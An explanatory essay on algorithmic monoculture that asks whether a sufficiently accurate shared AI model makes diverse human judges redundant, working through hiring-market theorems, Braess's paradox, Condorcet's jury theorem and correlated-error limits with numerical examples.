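# Whether a sufficiently accurate AI model removes the case for diverse decision-makers

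## What would it mean for one model to be accurate enough to replace many judges?

Employers, banks and public agencies use AI models to make or prepare decisions that many separate people used to make. They often use the same supplier. *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (Bommasani, Bana and colleagues, 2026) reports that by May 2023, more than 60% of the Fortune 100 (the hundred largest American companies by revenue) and eight of the ten largest US federal agencies used hiring algorithms from one vendor, HireVue.

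Letting everyone use one model can lead to worse decisions overall, even if that model is right more often than any person or rival model. The argument for letting everyone use it is that each decider who switches will make fewer mistakes, but what is best for each decider may not be best for all of them together. Kleinberg and Raghavan (2021), in *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare*, proved that two firms can hire worse people in total when they share a ranking of candidates that is more accurate than either firm's own.

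But the step sometimes works. A model that never erred would leave no errors to share, so keeping a second judge would not improve anyone's decisions. Somewhere between "slightly better than the rest" and "never wrong", there should therefore be a threshold of individual accuracy above which relying on the shared model alone is at least as good as keeping independent judges. The threshold may be so high that no real model reaches it, or so low that existing models have passed it.

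### The terms

Individual accuracy is how often a judge is right, or how close the judge's estimates are to the truth, when assessed alone. A radiologist or model that reads 90 of 100 test scans correctly has an individual accuracy of 90%. Collective accuracy is the quality of a group's decisions taken together, or of the single answer the group reaches. If three radiologists vote on every scan, their collective accuracy is the share of scans on which the majority is right.

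Two groups whose members are equally accurate can still differ in collective accuracy because of error correlation, the degree to which judges err on the same cases and in the same direction. Two translators who learned from the same faulty dictionary will mistranslate the same words, even if they have never met. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021), even voters who cast secret ballots and never talk to each other tend to err together, because they share evidence, concepts, methods and sometimes distractions such as heat and noise in the room. A shared model is an extreme case of a common cause of error.

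In a monoculture, all decision-makers of one kind rely on the same model, as when every bank in a country scores borrowers with one program. In a polyculture, they rely on different models or on their own judgment. For example, one bank might buy a model, another build its own, and a third leave the decision to its loan officers. *Picking on the Same Person* (Bommasani, Creel and colleagues, 2022) extends "monoculture" to models that are merely similar, for instance because they share training data. There is a good reason for this, since such models may well fail the same people. But the narrower sense lets us measure separately how similar the errors are. In that sense, two banks with different models and the same training data form a polyculture, though it may have very little decision diversity, which exists only where several judges make different errors.

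An ensemble is a system that combines the outputs of several models or judges into one answer, such as a service that averages the scores of five credit models. If every bank buys that averaged score, the result is a monoculture rather than a polyculture, because every bank is using the same ensemble. Hedden and Raghavan (2026) rest much of their defence of monoculture on this possibility in *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics*.

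### One hundred offices

Suppose an applicant who deserves approval applies to 100 offices. In one country, all the offices use the same model, which correctly approves 90% of such applicants. In another country, each office has its own judge, who is also right 90% of the time, and the judges err independently. The expected number of wrong refusals is ten in both countries.

With the shared model, nine applicants in ten are never wrongly refused, and the tenth is wrongly refused 100 times. With independent judges, about 97 applicants in 100 are wrongly refused between 4 and 16 times, and the chance of being wrongly refused 100 times is 0.1 to the power of 100, which is effectively zero. The average number of wrong refusals per applicant is the same in both countries, but the standard deviation is 30 with the shared model and 3 with independent judges.

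An applicant wrongly rejected by one office gains from trying another only if the second might judge differently. In *Monoculture Robust Learning*, Cohen, Kleinberg and Reingold (2026) use the term conjunctive error for cases where all of *k* models misclassify the same person. If each model errs on that person with probability *q*, and each learned from its own separate sample of data, the probability that all of them err is *q* to the power *k*. With *q* at 10%, that probability is 1% for two offices and 0.1% for three. If the offices all use copies of one model, it stays at 10% however many the applicant tries. Cohen and colleagues also describe how, when shared training data contain no member of some small group of qualified people, every model may reject the whole group while its overall accuracy remains high.

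Bommasani and colleagues measure how much failures cluster, separately from how many there are. They divide the observed rate at which people fail everywhere by the product of the separate failure rates, which is the rate expected if failures were independent. A ratio of 1 means no more clustering than chance predicts. For two of the offices above, the ratio is 1 with independent judges and 10 with the shared model (10% observed against 1% expected), although all the offices are equally accurate.

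Real decisions lie somewhere between these extremes. Bommasani, Bana and colleagues obtained records covering about 3.4 million applicants and 156 employers from pymetrics, a vendor that screens job applicants by their play in online games. Of the applicants who tried for ten positions, 4% received a negative recommendation for all ten, more than independent decisions would have produced. An applicant would have had to apply to 25 positions to bring the risk of being rejected for all of them below 0.1%, compared with 10 if the decisions had been independent. Most of the vendor's models served a single company, so employers sharing an identical model cannot fully explain the pattern. The records show that rejections clustered, but not that errors did, since some applicants may have suited none of the jobs they tried for. Still, when the researchers ran every applicant through every model,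 at least one model recommended each of them.

### Three situations

How much the pattern of errors matters depends on what happens to the decisions afterwards, and people debating monoculture often mix up three situations.

Some groups of judges, such as juries and panels of forecasters, all answer the same question and combine their answers by voting or averaging. Errors that differ can then cancel. If three independent judges are each right 90% of the time, their majority is right 97.2% of the time, because all three are right in 72.9% of cases and exactly two are right in another 24.3%. A model must therefore be right 97.2% of the time to replace the panel outright, even though 91% would make it more accurate than any single member. If all 100 independent offices voted on one application, their majority would almost never be wrong, so a model would have to be nearly perfect to replace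 them.

A model can be much less accurate and still replace many judges if those judges make the same errors. In *Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets* (2026), groups of AI agents bet on the answers to questions, with some agents instructed to mislead. Ten honest agents running on the same language model were worth only about 1.4 independent forecasters. The market of ten was right 67.6% of the time and a single agent working alone 70.2%, a difference within the margin of error, so one agent could have replaced the ten with no visible loss of accuracy.

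Hiring is different because many firms choose separately from one pool, nobody combines their opinions, and each hire makes a candidate unavailable to the other firms. In Kleinberg and Raghavan's model, two firms move in random order, and each hires the highest remaining candidate on its ranking. Individual accuracy is how closely a ranking follows the true order of the candidates, and collective accuracy is the total quality of the two people hired. If the firms share a ranking, the second firm takes the next name on a list whose mistakes have already affected the first hire, whereas a firm with its own ranking judges the remaining candidates independently. A sufficiently accurate shared ranking makes up for this, because as its errors approach zero, the firms hire the two best candidates. The accuracy required depends on the kind of mistakes in the rankings and on how much the candidates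 differ in quality.

The effect of clustered rejections also depends on whether the number of places is fixed. Hedden and Raghavan point out that when the number of jobs is fixed, a monoculture affects who ends up without a job but hardly affects how many people do. Evidence about rejection at the screening stage, like that from pymetrics, therefore does not by itself settle how many people a shared model would keep out of work. The 100 offices had no limit on how many people they could approve, so an error by the shared model shut out someone whose approval would have displaced nobody. Hedden and Raghavan's example of a field without scarcity is film awards, where every festival can honour the same actor.

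Finally, many decision-makers may handle separate cases but share the consequences of error. The Bank of England's *Financial Stability in Focus* report of April 2025 describes lenders whose widely used models have a common weakness, leading many firms to misjudge the same risks and misprice credit together. This can happen without the lenders voting together or competing for the same borrower.

Belgaid (2026), in *Algorithmic Monoculture in Machine Learning-based Site-Specific Fertilizer Recommendation*, analyses such a case for farms that follow a model's advice on fertiliser. Each recommendation contains an error specific to the farm and an error shared by all farms that use the same model. Over thousands of farms, the farm-specific errors largely cancel, while the shared errors add up. Using the same model on different cases makes errors coincide only through this shared part. Belgaid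 then adds a social cost that grows with the square of the total error.

The square makes a large difference. Suppose the 100 offices are lenders with different borrowers, and the shared model is either right about every borrower or wrong about every one, as it might be when it misreads a recession. If damage grows in proportion to the number of wrong decisions, the two countries fare equally well on average, and the threshold is 90%. If damage grows with the square of that number, the expected damage is 1,000 units with the shared model (a 10% chance of 100 squared) and 109 with independent judges. The shared model would have to be right 98.9% of the time to do as well.

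Belgaid gives a general condition for two models. Write *r*₁ for the expected squared error of the better model and *r*₂ for that of the worse one, ρ for the share of error that is common to all users of a model, and λ for the weight of the social cost. With many farms, and with no correlation between the common errors of the two models, giving everyone the better model is best only if

*r*₁ ≤ *r*₂ / (1 + 2ρλ).

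When λ is zero, any advantage in accuracy is enough. At Belgaid's illustrative values, ρ = 0.25 and λ = 20, the better model's error must be no more than one eleventh of the other's. Nobody has measured ρ or λ for real farms, so this figure shows how demanding the threshold can become but doesn't estimate where it lies. The gain from diversity also shrinks as the models' common errors become more alike, and in Belgaid's calculations it nearly disappears at a correlation of 0.95.

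This benefit differs from that of an ensemble. Each farm still follows one model, and the advantage appears only in the total across farms. A farm that receives the less accurate model gets worse advice than it could have had.

### Diversity for its results and diversity for its own sake

All these calculations treat diversity as a means. Baum and Owe (2024), in *On the Intrinsic Value of Diversity*, distinguish this instrumental value from final value, the value of something as an end. Their example of instrumental value is a varied set of tools, which is worth having because it helps to complete complex tasks. If one tool did every job at least as well as the whole set, that reason for keeping the others would be gone. The instrumental case for diversity among judges has the same form and is open to the same reply.

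Some philosophers think diversity is also good in itself. In *The Intrinsic Value of Diversity*, Schwitzgebel (2026) asks readers to imagine a distant planet with which we will never have contact. Would they hope that its inhabitants share all of their own opinions and values, or that they differ? He expects readers to hope for difference, including in ethics, and admits that this appeals to a judgment they already hold and is not a proof. *A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment* (2024) similarly lists pluralism as a value in itself, separately from its technical benefits for AI systems.

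Greater accuracy can't refute a view of this second kind, because the view doesn't depend on diversity leading to better decisions. It can only outweigh the value of diversity, and a modest gain in accuracy may be enough to do so. Baum and Owe conclude that many types of diversity have some intrinsic value, but that this value may be weak compared with other values. Few people, for example, would accept many more missed cancers for the sake of variety among radiologists.

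Even the instrumental case for diversity rests on more than avoiding mistakes. Schwitzgebel reports three benefits that Olivia Bailey and Thi Nguyen find in moral diversity: a society whose members care about different things can pursue more goals, a few unusual moral visions may turn out to be advances, and people can adopt priorities that suit their temperaments. A model's accuracy is directly relevant to the second benefit but only loosely to the other two. Calling a model more accurate also assumes that there is a correct answer. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that jury theorems apply only to decisions that can be correct or incorrect by a standard outside the vote. Such a standard exists for whether a defendant committed a crime, but philosophers dispute whether one exists for moral questions.

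## How can a more accurate shared model lead to worse decisions overall?

Two firms that hire from the same pool don't vote on candidates, so their errors don't cancel as a panel's do. Kleinberg and Raghavan use a model small enough to work through by hand to show that the firms can still do worse by sharing a ranking, even one better than anything they could produce alone.

### Two firms and two kinds of ranking

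Each candidate has the same value to both firms, but neither firm can see the true order of candidates by value. Each firm instead relies on a ranking that contains random errors. It can use one from its own human judge, with accuracy θ_H, or one from a vendor, with higher accuracy θ_A. The two firms' human judges make errors independently, but the vendor gives every customer the same ranking, including its errors.

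Each firm chooses between its judge and the vendor, knowing how accurate both are. The firms then hire in random order, each taking the highest-ranked candidate still available on its list. Candidates accept any offer they get, and collective accuracy is again the total value of the two hires.

Kleinberg and Raghavan also assume that the probability of each possible ranking changes smoothly with θ. They assume that a higher θ improves the top choice on average, and doesn't make it worse on average when some candidates have already left the pool. Finally, they assume that as θ grows without limit, the probability that the ranking matches the true order approaches 1. This last assumption strongly affects what the theorem implies about very accurate models.

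### What a fresh list adds

The Mallows model, a standard way of describing imperfect rankings, makes a ranking less likely the more pairs of candidates it has in the wrong order. If *d* is the number of such pairs, then

P(ranking) = φ⁻ᵈ / Z,

where Z is the sum of φ⁻ᵈ over all possible rankings, so that the probabilities add up to 1. The number φ is always above 1 and measures accuracy (θ is simply φ − 1). When φ is 2, every additional wrong pair halves a ranking's probability.

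The following example is calculated from the formula and is not a result from the paper. Three candidates are worth 1, 0.5 and 0, and the judges have φ = 2. The six possible rankings have weights of 1, ½, ½, ¼, ¼ and ⅛, so a judge puts the best candidate first 57.1% of the time, the middle one 28.6% and the worst 14.3%.

Suppose for now that the vendor's list is exactly as accurate as a judge's. The first hire is worth 0.714 on average with either list. The second hire is worth 0.5 if both firms use the vendor's list and 0.527 if they use their own judges. The total is therefore 1.241 with two independent judges and 1.214 with the shared list.

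The extra 0.027 comes entirely from how often the firm hiring second ranks the remaining two candidates correctly.

| Candidate already hired | How often this happens | Remaining two in the right order on a separate list | Remaining two in the right order on the shared list |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best | 57.1% | 66.7% | 66.7% |
| Middle | 28.6% | 76.2% | 66.7% |
| Worst | 14.3% | 66.7% | 66.7% |

The two options differ only in the middle row, where the first firm hires the middle candidate. A list that starts with the middle candidate has already placed the best candidate too low, and it is more likely than usual to have placed the best below the worst too. If the second firm uses a list from another judge instead, it ranks those two correctly more often, by 9.5 percentage points. The best candidate is worth 1 and the worst 0, and the first firm hires the middle candidate 28.6% of the time,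 so the average gain is 28.6% of 0.095, or 0.027. In the other rows, the remaining candidates are neighbours in the true order. With φ = 2, a Mallows ranking gets any two neighbours right two times in three, wherever it places the third candidate, so both lists are equally accurate.

### The conditions and the theorem

Kleinberg and Raghavan's main result depends on two properties that only some ways of making mistakes have, not on the Mallows model specifically.

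They call one of them a preference for the first position. Take two independent rankings of equal accuracy, π and σ, and consider only the cases in which they have different names at the top. The top name on π must still be worth more, on average, than the name below it:

E[π₁ − π₂ | π₁ ≠ σ₁] > 0,

where π₁ and π₂ are the values of the first and second names on π, and σ₁ is the value of the first name on σ. This may look too obvious to need stating, but disagreement is evidence that at least one of the lists has the wrong person at the top. In the illustration, the top name is worth 0.214 more than the runner-up across all lists, and only 0.048 more when the other list disagrees.

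The condition holds exactly when the firm hiring second prefers an independent ranking to an equally accurate copy of its rival's. An independent ranking helps when it has someone other than the rival's hire at the top, because the firm then gets its first choice instead of the second choice on the shared list. If the rival's hire is at the top of both lists, the firm must take its own runner-up, who is no better on average than the shared list's. The illustrative judges disagree four times in seven, and four sevenths of 0.048 is again 0.027. Kleinberg and Raghavan compare this to a committee with two posts to fill. When the condition holds, the committee should hire its favourite, then rank everyone afresh the next day and hire the best remaining candidate on the new list, rather than take the runner-up from the first.

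The other property, a preference for weaker competition, means that a firm that uses its own judge and hires second must do better, on average, when its rival has chosen from a less accurate ranking. Let σ be a more accurate ranking, let π and τ be less accurate rankings, and let π₁⁽⁻ˢ⁾ be the value of the top candidate on π after candidate *s* is removed. The expected value of π₁⁽⁻ˢ⁾ must be smaller when *s* is the top candidate on σ than when *s* is the top candidate on τ. In the illustration, the expected value of the second firm's hire is 0.527 after a rival with an ordinary judge, 0.513 after a rival whose ranking has φ = 2.2, and 0.333 after a rival that always takes the best candidate.

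By the theorem, when both conditions hold, for every level of human accuracy θ_H there is some higher accuracy θ_A for the vendor's ranking at which each firm does strictly better using that ranking, whatever its rival does. At that θ_A, however, the two firms' total would be higher if both used their judges.

The proof compares three expected values of a firm's hire as θ_A rises and θ_H stays fixed: *f* when both firms use the vendor, *g* when the firm keeps its judge and the rival uses the vendor, and *h* when both keep their judges. Each is an average over hiring first and hiring second.

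When the vendor is only as accurate as a judge, *f* is below *g* because of the preference for the first position. When the vendor is nearly perfect, *f* is above *g* because a firm only hurts itself by keeping a fallible judge. Both quantities change smoothly with the vendor's accuracy, so they must be equal at some accuracy in between. At that point, a firm whose rival uses the vendor does equally well with either ranking. But the rival's ranking is better than a judge's, so *g* is below *h* because of the preference for weaker competition. Since *f* equals *g*, *f* is also below *h*.

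A small enough increase in the vendor's accuracy raises *f* above *g* but leaves it below *h*. A firm will now use the vendor if its rival does. If its rival keeps its own judge, the firm would use the vendor even without the increase, because the vendor's list is more accurate than that of the firm's own judge and no less independent of the rival's. Both firms therefore adopt the shared ranking, and each gets *f* when it could have had *h*.

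### How both firms end up worse off

Suppose the vendor's list has φ_A = 2.2, so it puts the best candidate first 60.2% of the time, compared with 57.1% for a judge. With the same three candidates, a firm's hire has the following expected value.

| | Rival uses its judge | Rival uses the vendor |
|---|---|---|
| Firm uses its judge | 0.621 | 0.614 |
| Firm uses the vendor | 0.641 | 0.619 |

The bottom number is larger in both columns, so a firm should use the vendor. But when both firms do, each gets 0.619, less than the 0.621 each would get if the vendor did not exist. Hedden and Raghavan connect this result to the prisoner's dilemma, in which each of two people gains by betraying the other whatever the other does, though both would be better off if neither did. The four numbers in the table rank the outcomes in the same order.

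The total falls only when the second firm switches to the vendor. If one firm switches, it gains 0.020 and its rival loses 0.007, so the total rises from 1.241 to 1.254. If the rival then switches too, it gains 0.006 but the first firm loses 0.021, so the total falls to 1.239. The best arrangement is therefore a polyculture in which one firm uses the better ranking and the other keeps its judge, but the firm with the judge gains by switching.

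Varying the vendor's accuracy shows where this trouble begins and ends.

| Vendor puts the best candidate first | φ_A | What the firms do | Total value of the hires |
|---|---|---|---|
| 57.1% to 59.3% | 2 to 2.14 | One uses the vendor, the other its judge | Higher than if both or neither used the vendor |
| 59.3% to 60.5% | 2.14 to 2.22 | Both use the vendor | Lower than if neither did |
| 60.5% to 64.3% | 2.22 to 2.52 | Both use the vendor | Higher than if neither did, lower than if only one did |
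| Above 64.3% | Above 2.52 | Both use the vendor | Higher than if one or neither did |

At the 59.3% boundary, a tiny improvement in the vendor's list makes the firms' decisions worse overall, because the second firm then adopts the list and the total drops from 1.250 to 1.231.

Kleinberg and Raghavan point out a complication in the top row. When the vendor is only slightly better than the judges, the firms may also settle into each using the vendor with some probability. In that case the harm starts as soon as the vendor passes human accuracy. A firm randomises only if both options earn it the same on average, so it earns what it would with its judge. That is less than it would earn if both firms used judges, because its rival now sometimes uses the more accurate vendor.

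According to the table, the shared model must pick the best candidate 60.5% of the time to match two firms that both keep their judges, and 64.3% of the time to match the best mixture of model and judge. The higher threshold is the right one for deciding whether a human judge still has anything to contribute.

### The likeness to a new road

Kleinberg and Raghavan describe their result as a kind of Braess's paradox. The mathematician Dietrich Braess found in 1968 that adding a road to a network can make every driver's journey longer.

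Nagurney and Nagurney (2020) describe Braess's example in *The Braess Paradox*. Six cars travel from one place to another, with a choice of two routes. On each route, one stretch has a travel cost of ten times the number of cars on it, and the other has a travel cost of 50 plus the number of cars on it. Three cars take each route, so each driver's total cost is 30 + 53 = 83. A new link then connects the midpoints of the two routes, with a travel cost of 10 plus the number of cars on it. A driver can now combine the two stretches that have low costs when empty, for a total of about 70 at existing traffic levels. Drivers switch until two cars are using each of the three possible paths. Each driver's total cost is then 92, and no driver can reduce it by switching back.

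In both cases the new option is better for whoever takes it up, but most of the harm it causes falls on others. A driver who uses the link adds to the traffic on stretches that others need. A firm that starts using the same vendor's list as its rival stops judging independently, and its independent judgment had made the list so profitable for the rival.

Nagurney and Nagurney stress that the paradox occurs only when drivers choose their own routes. A central controller who assigned routes would leave the new link empty. Similarly, in the harmful range, a controller would let only one of the two firms use the vendor. Tolls can also lead drivers to the controller's solution, and a fee for using the vendor could do the same for the firms. At φ_A = 2.2, a fee worth between 0.006 and 0.020 would be low enough for one firm to pay, but once that firm was using the vendor, the other would find the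 fee too high.

The traffic paradox also occurs only within a limited range, which for these roads is between 2.58 and 8.89 cars. With fewer cars, everyone takes the new link and benefits, and with more cars, nobody uses it. Braess's paradox shows that new roads can do harm, not that they usually do. Similarly, the theorem about hiring shows only that a more accurate shared model can lead to worse decisions overall.

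### How large the loss is

The losses that Kleinberg and Raghavan calculate are small. In one case, they draw the values of three candidates from a uniform distribution centred on zero and give the rankings Gaussian errors. The total can then be about 4% lower with the shared ranking than with two judges. In another, three firms hire from four candidates whose values lie between 0 and 1, with φ_A = 2 and φ_H = 1.75. Each firm gets about 0.551 with the shared ranking and would have got 0.552 with its own judge. The shared ranking does slightly worse here even though, by the Mallows formula, the vendor picks the best candidate 53.3% of the time and a judge 48.0%.

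The percentage loss depends on where zero is set on the scale of candidates' values. In the three-candidate illustration, the largest loss when both firms adopt is 0.010, which is 0.8% of the total if the worst candidate is worth nothing. If the average candidate is worth nothing instead, so that the values are 0.5, 0 and −0.5, the same loss is 4.2% of the total. Negative values make sense when a worker can cost more in wages than they produce. If each hire in the original illustration costs 0.62 in wages, the two firms together make a profit of 0.0015 with their judges and a loss of 0.0012 with a shared list of φ_A = 2.2. Kleinberg and Raghavan construct cases of this kind, in which the total changes sign, and conclude that no ratio can bound the harm in general. *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* (Kleinberg, Sinanaj and Tardos, 2026) proves that if no candidate has a negative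 value, and under fairly mild conditions on the rankings, firms choosing for themselves always achieve at least half the best possible total.

The Mallows model can also exaggerate the danger. The chance of misranking two candidates depends on their places in the true order but not on how much they differ in quality, so confusing a brilliant candidate with a hopeless one is as likely as confusing two near-equals in the same places. Increasing the differences between candidates can therefore make the loss arbitrarily large. Real judges presumably find large differences easier to see. Kleinberg and Raghavan advise caution about the result for this reason, and Raghavan's later paper with Hedden describes the loss as modest and limited to particular conditions.

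Even so, a small loss of this kind could last a long time, because no obvious failure would reveal it. A firm that tests the vendor's ranking against its own judge's will correctly find that the vendor's is better. To discover the loss, it would have to compare a market in which every firm uses the vendor with one in which none does, and a single firm can't run that experiment.

### Mistakes that do no extra harm when shared

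Whether sharing a ranking hurts depends on the kind of errors in it. In another family of models, random utility models, a judge sees each candidate's true value plus a random error and ranks the candidates by the result. Kleinberg and Raghavan prove that both conditions hold with three candidates for Gaussian errors and for Laplacian errors, which are more often very small or very large. With 15 candidates, the preference for the first position can fail for Laplacian errors. When it fails, a firm hiring second does better with a copy of its rival's ranking than with an independent one of the same accuracy. Kleinberg and Raghavan leave the question open for Gaussian errors with more than three candidates.

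The preference for weaker competition can fail too. A firm hiring second can do better when its rival is more accurate, because the rival may leave it an easier choice. In one counterexample, the candidates are worth 3, 2 and 0, and judges usually misjudge each by one point in either direction. A slightly more accurate rival hires the candidate worth 2 a little more often and the candidate worth 0 a little less often. If the rival hires the candidate worth 2, the second firm can easily tell the other two apart and almost always gets the one worth 3. If the rival hires the candidate worth 0, the second firm picks the candidate worth 2 over the one worth 3 about a quarter of the time, and gets about 2.75 on average.

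The effect disappears in the well-known Plackett-Luce model, which fills each place on a list by a lottery among the remaining candidates, giving a candidate of value *x* a weight of exp(θ*x*). Once the first candidate is taken, each remaining candidate is as likely to be next on the old list as to be the highest remaining on a new list of the same accuracy. A firm therefore gains nothing from a fresh ranking, and Kleinberg and Raghavan conclude that it should always use the most accurate ranking available, whatever its rival does.

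The threshold therefore can't be determined from a model's individual accuracy alone. Suppose the three candidates worth 1, 0.5 and 0 are ranked by a Plackett-Luce lottery with θ = 1.386, which gives them weights of 4, 2 and 1. The best candidate then comes first 57.1% of the time, the middle one 28.6% and the worst 14.3%, the same rates as in the Mallows illustration. But when a Plackett-Luce list wrongly starts with the middle candidate, it has the other two in the right order 80% of the time, and so does a new list. Two firms therefore get a total of 1.252 whether or not they share a list. The shared model needs to be right only 57.1% of the time to match two independent judges, compared with 60.5% in the Mallows model. The thresholds differ because a wrong first choice on a Mallows list makes another mistake on the same list more likely, which isn't the case with Plackett-Luce.

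### What the theorem implies about very accurate models

If the theorem's conditions hold, then for any level of human accuracy there is a more accurate shared ranking that both firms will choose even though it lowers the total.

But under the theorem's assumptions, the harm from a shared model must disappear at some point before the model is perfect, because a ranking of unlimited accuracy is assumed to match the true order. The theorem also assumes that both firms share one true order. If they need different kinds of worker, a single ranking cannot be perfect for both.

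In the illustration, the vendor matches two judges at an accuracy not far above that of a single judge, and this threshold moves little when the details change. The vendor must pick the best candidate 61.7% of the time if the middle candidate is almost worthless, and 59.9% of the time if the middle candidate is almost as good as the best. With more accurate judges, the threshold is higher but closer to a single judge's accuracy. The vendor needs 83.3% when a judge picks the best candidate 80.6% of the time (φ = 5), and 91.2% when a judge does so 90.1% of the time (φ = 10).

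Kleinberg and Raghavan computed the best choices for five self-interested firms hiring in a fixed order from six candidates. When the model is much better than the judges, all five should use it, and when it is only slightly better, only the firm that hires first should. In between, all 16 possible patterns in which the first firm uses the model occur in some case, including ones in which the firms alternate between model and judge. So there may be no single accuracy at which judges stop being useful to every firm at once.

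All of these figures also assume that the judges err independently, which Hedden and Raghavan find implausible. Hiring managers, for example, tend to overestimate attractive candidates and underestimate those with a foreign accent. Suppose that the two judges in the illustration produce the same list in some share of cases because they have the same prejudices, and otherwise err independently. If that share is one half, the vendor needs to pick the best candidate only 58.8% of the time to match them. Once the share passes about 37%, the harmful range disappears, because any vendor good enough for both firms to adopt already produces a higher total than the two judges. The threshold for a single adopter stays at 64.3%, because that comparison involves only one judge.

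## How accurate must a model be before other opinions add nothing?

Unlike competing firms, the members of a medical board, a jury or a panel of forecasters pool their opinions, so a model that replaces them has to be at least as accurate as their pooled answer. Even then, the group may be useful, because combining its answer with the model's may be more accurate than using either alone. Other opinions add nothing only when the best possible combination is no more accurate than the model alone, which can require the model to be far more accurate than the group.

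### Condorcet's jury theorem

The French mathematician and philosopher Condorcet published the basic result about pooled judgments in 1785. Shapley and Grofman (1984), in *Optimizing group judgmental accuracy in the presence of interdependencies*, state it in modern form. An odd number *N* of judges must choose between two answers, one of which is right, and before anyone votes both are equally likely. Each judge is right with the same probability *p*, the judges err independently, and the majority decides. The probability that the majority is right is then

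P(N) = Σ C(N, h) pʰ (1 − p)ᴺ⁻ʰ, summed from h = (N + 1)/2 to N,

where C(N, h) is the number of ways to choose which *h* judges are right. If *p* is above one half, this probability rises with every pair of judges added and approaches 1. If *p* is below one half, it falls towards 0.

If judges vote independently and each is right more often than not, their majority becomes more accurate as judges are added. Suppose each judge is right 60% of the time. A majority of three is then right 65% of the time, a majority of 11 about 75%, and a majority of 101 about 98%. A model would therefore need to be right about 98% of the time to match the majority of 101 such judges. A model that is right 99% of the time matches the majority of about 130.

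### Giving better judges more weight

Majority rule wastes information when some judges are much better than others. Shapley and Grofman describe a group of five in which two members are right 90% of the time and three are right 60% of the time. One of the two best members deciding alone would be right 90% of the time, but all five voting as equals are right only 87.7% of the time, because the three weaker members can outvote the two stronger ones. If the two best members decide whenever they agree, and the other three vote to break the tie when they don't, accuracy rises to 92.7%, so the weaker members can improve the group's decisions when their votes count for less.

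The best rule for independent judges gives each of them the weight

w = ln(p / (1 − p))

and chooses the answer with the greater total weight behind it. Shapley and Grofman present this result and refer for the proof to earlier work, including Nitzan and Paroush's *Optimal Decision Rules in Uncertain Dichotomous Choice Situations* (1982). It follows from Bayes' rule. The odds start at even, and a vote from a judge with accuracy *p* multiplies the odds in favour of that judge's answer by p/(1 − p). Independence is what allows us to multiply one vote after another, and taking logarithms turns the multiplication into addition. A judge's weight depends only on that judge's own accuracy, not on who else is in the group.

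If every judge is right more than half the time, one of them should decide alone exactly when that judge's weight exceeds the others' combined weight. For example, three judges with accuracies of 55%, 60% and 70% have weights of 0.201, 0.405 and 0.847, so the best judge outweighs the other two combined and should ignore them. If the weakest judge improves to 65%, that judge's weight rises to 0.619, and the two less accurate judges outweigh the best one when they agree. Majority rule is then best, and it is right 71.9% of the time.

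A model with 99% accuracy has a weight of 4.595, and a judge with 60% accuracy has a weight of 0.405. Eleven such judges have a total weight of 4.460, so they cannot overturn the model even if they all disagree with it. Twelve have a total weight of 4.866, so they can overturn it, but only if they are unanimous. The number of judges needed to overturn a model depends heavily on their accuracy.

| Accuracy of each independent judge | How many a 99% model can ignore | How many a 99.9% model can ignore |
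|---|---|---|
| 60% | 11 | 17 |
| 70% | 5 | 8 |
| 80% | 3 | 4 |
| 90% | 2 | 3 |

For each additional judge who is right 60% of the time, the model needs 1.5 times the odds of being right, so cutting its errors to a tenth makes only a few more judges redundant. For all 101 judges to add nothing, the model would have to err less than about once in 600 quadrillion cases.

This threshold is so high partly because it counts any improvement, however small. With twelve judges, the best rule overturns the 99% model only when all twelve disagree with it. In a million cases, that corrects the model about 22 times and replaces a right answer with a wrong one about 17 times, a net gain of five, which is too small to justify paying twelve people. With 101 judges, the best rule overturns the model when at least 57 disagree with it, and the error rate falls from 1% to about 0.26%. A majority vote of the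 judges alone would be wrong 2.1% of the time, so a group that is less accurate than the model can still remove almost three quarters of its errors.

Other opinions may affect how much confidence a decision deserves even when they cannot change it. If one 60% judge disagrees with the 99% model, the probability that the model is right falls from 99% to 98.5%. If eleven such judges disagree, it falls to 53%. The model's answer is still more likely to be right than wrong, but anyone who can order another test or postpone the decision should probably do so.

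The calculation also assumes that both answers are equally likely at the start. Shapley and Grofman note that if one is less likely, it should need more than half of the total weight to win, while the judges' own weights stay the same. Suppose a disease affects one person in 100 and a model recognises both sick and healthy people correctly 99% of the time. When it reports the disease, the odds are 1/99 × 99, or exactly even, so a single 60% judge can settle the matter. When it reports no disease, 23 such judges would have to disagree to overturn it. Other opinions can therefore matter much more for one of the model's answers than for the other. *A General Theorem and Eight Corollaries in Search of a Correct Decision* extends the analysis to decision-makers with preferences and biases between the alternatives.

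### Errors that a crowd cannot remove

All these figures depend on independence, and without it the power of large groups shrinks quickly. The effect is easiest to calculate for estimates of a quantity, such as next year's inflation. Suppose *n* judges make estimates that are right on average, so that no judge is consistently too high or too low. Each judge's errors have variance σ² (the average squared error), and the errors of any two judges have correlation ρ. The variance of the sum of their errors contains *n* variances and n(n − 1) covariances, each equal to ρσ². Dividing by n² gives the variance of the average:

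σ² (ρ + (1 − ρ)/n).

As the crowd grows, the second term in the brackets shrinks toward zero, but the first does not. Suppose a single judge's standard error (the square root of the variance) is 1 and ρ is 0.2. The average of ten judges has a standard error of 0.529, and the average of 100 has 0.456. The standard error stays above 0.447 however many judges are added.

*Why Are Experts Correlated?* calculates that n judges are equivalent to n/(1 + (n − 1)ρ) independent ones, where ρ is the correlation between judges. At a correlation of 0.2, ten judges are equivalent to 3.6 independent ones and 100 are equivalent to 4.8. The total approaches five as more judges are added. *Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources* concludes that the value of each further source can fall very quickly when sources are positively dependent.

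Ensembles of machines have the same limit. A random forest is a program that averages the predictions of many decision trees, each built with some randomness from the same data. O'Connell (2026), in *Random Forests as Statistical Procedures*, separates the error that disappears with more trees from the error that would remain even with infinitely many. Some error remains because several trees reuse the same training outcomes and because trees generated separately still divide the data in similar ways. Adding trees to the same forest therefore can't substitute for a judge whose errors come from a different source.

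A crowd can make up for less accurate members if their estimates differ enough. In a very large crowd, the variance of the average is ρσ², which equals σ² − (1 − ρ)σ². The subtracted term, (1 − ρ)σ², is the expected spread of the members' estimates around their own average. An extra unit of individual squared error therefore doesn't make the average less accurate if it comes with an extra unit of spread. *The Composition of Optimally Wise Crowds* reports the same kind of linear exchange between accuracy and diversity in large forecasting groups. If less accurate people with σ² = 1.5 and ρ = 0.1 replaced the crowd with σ² = 1 and ρ = 0.2, the variance of the average would fall from 0.20 to 0.15.

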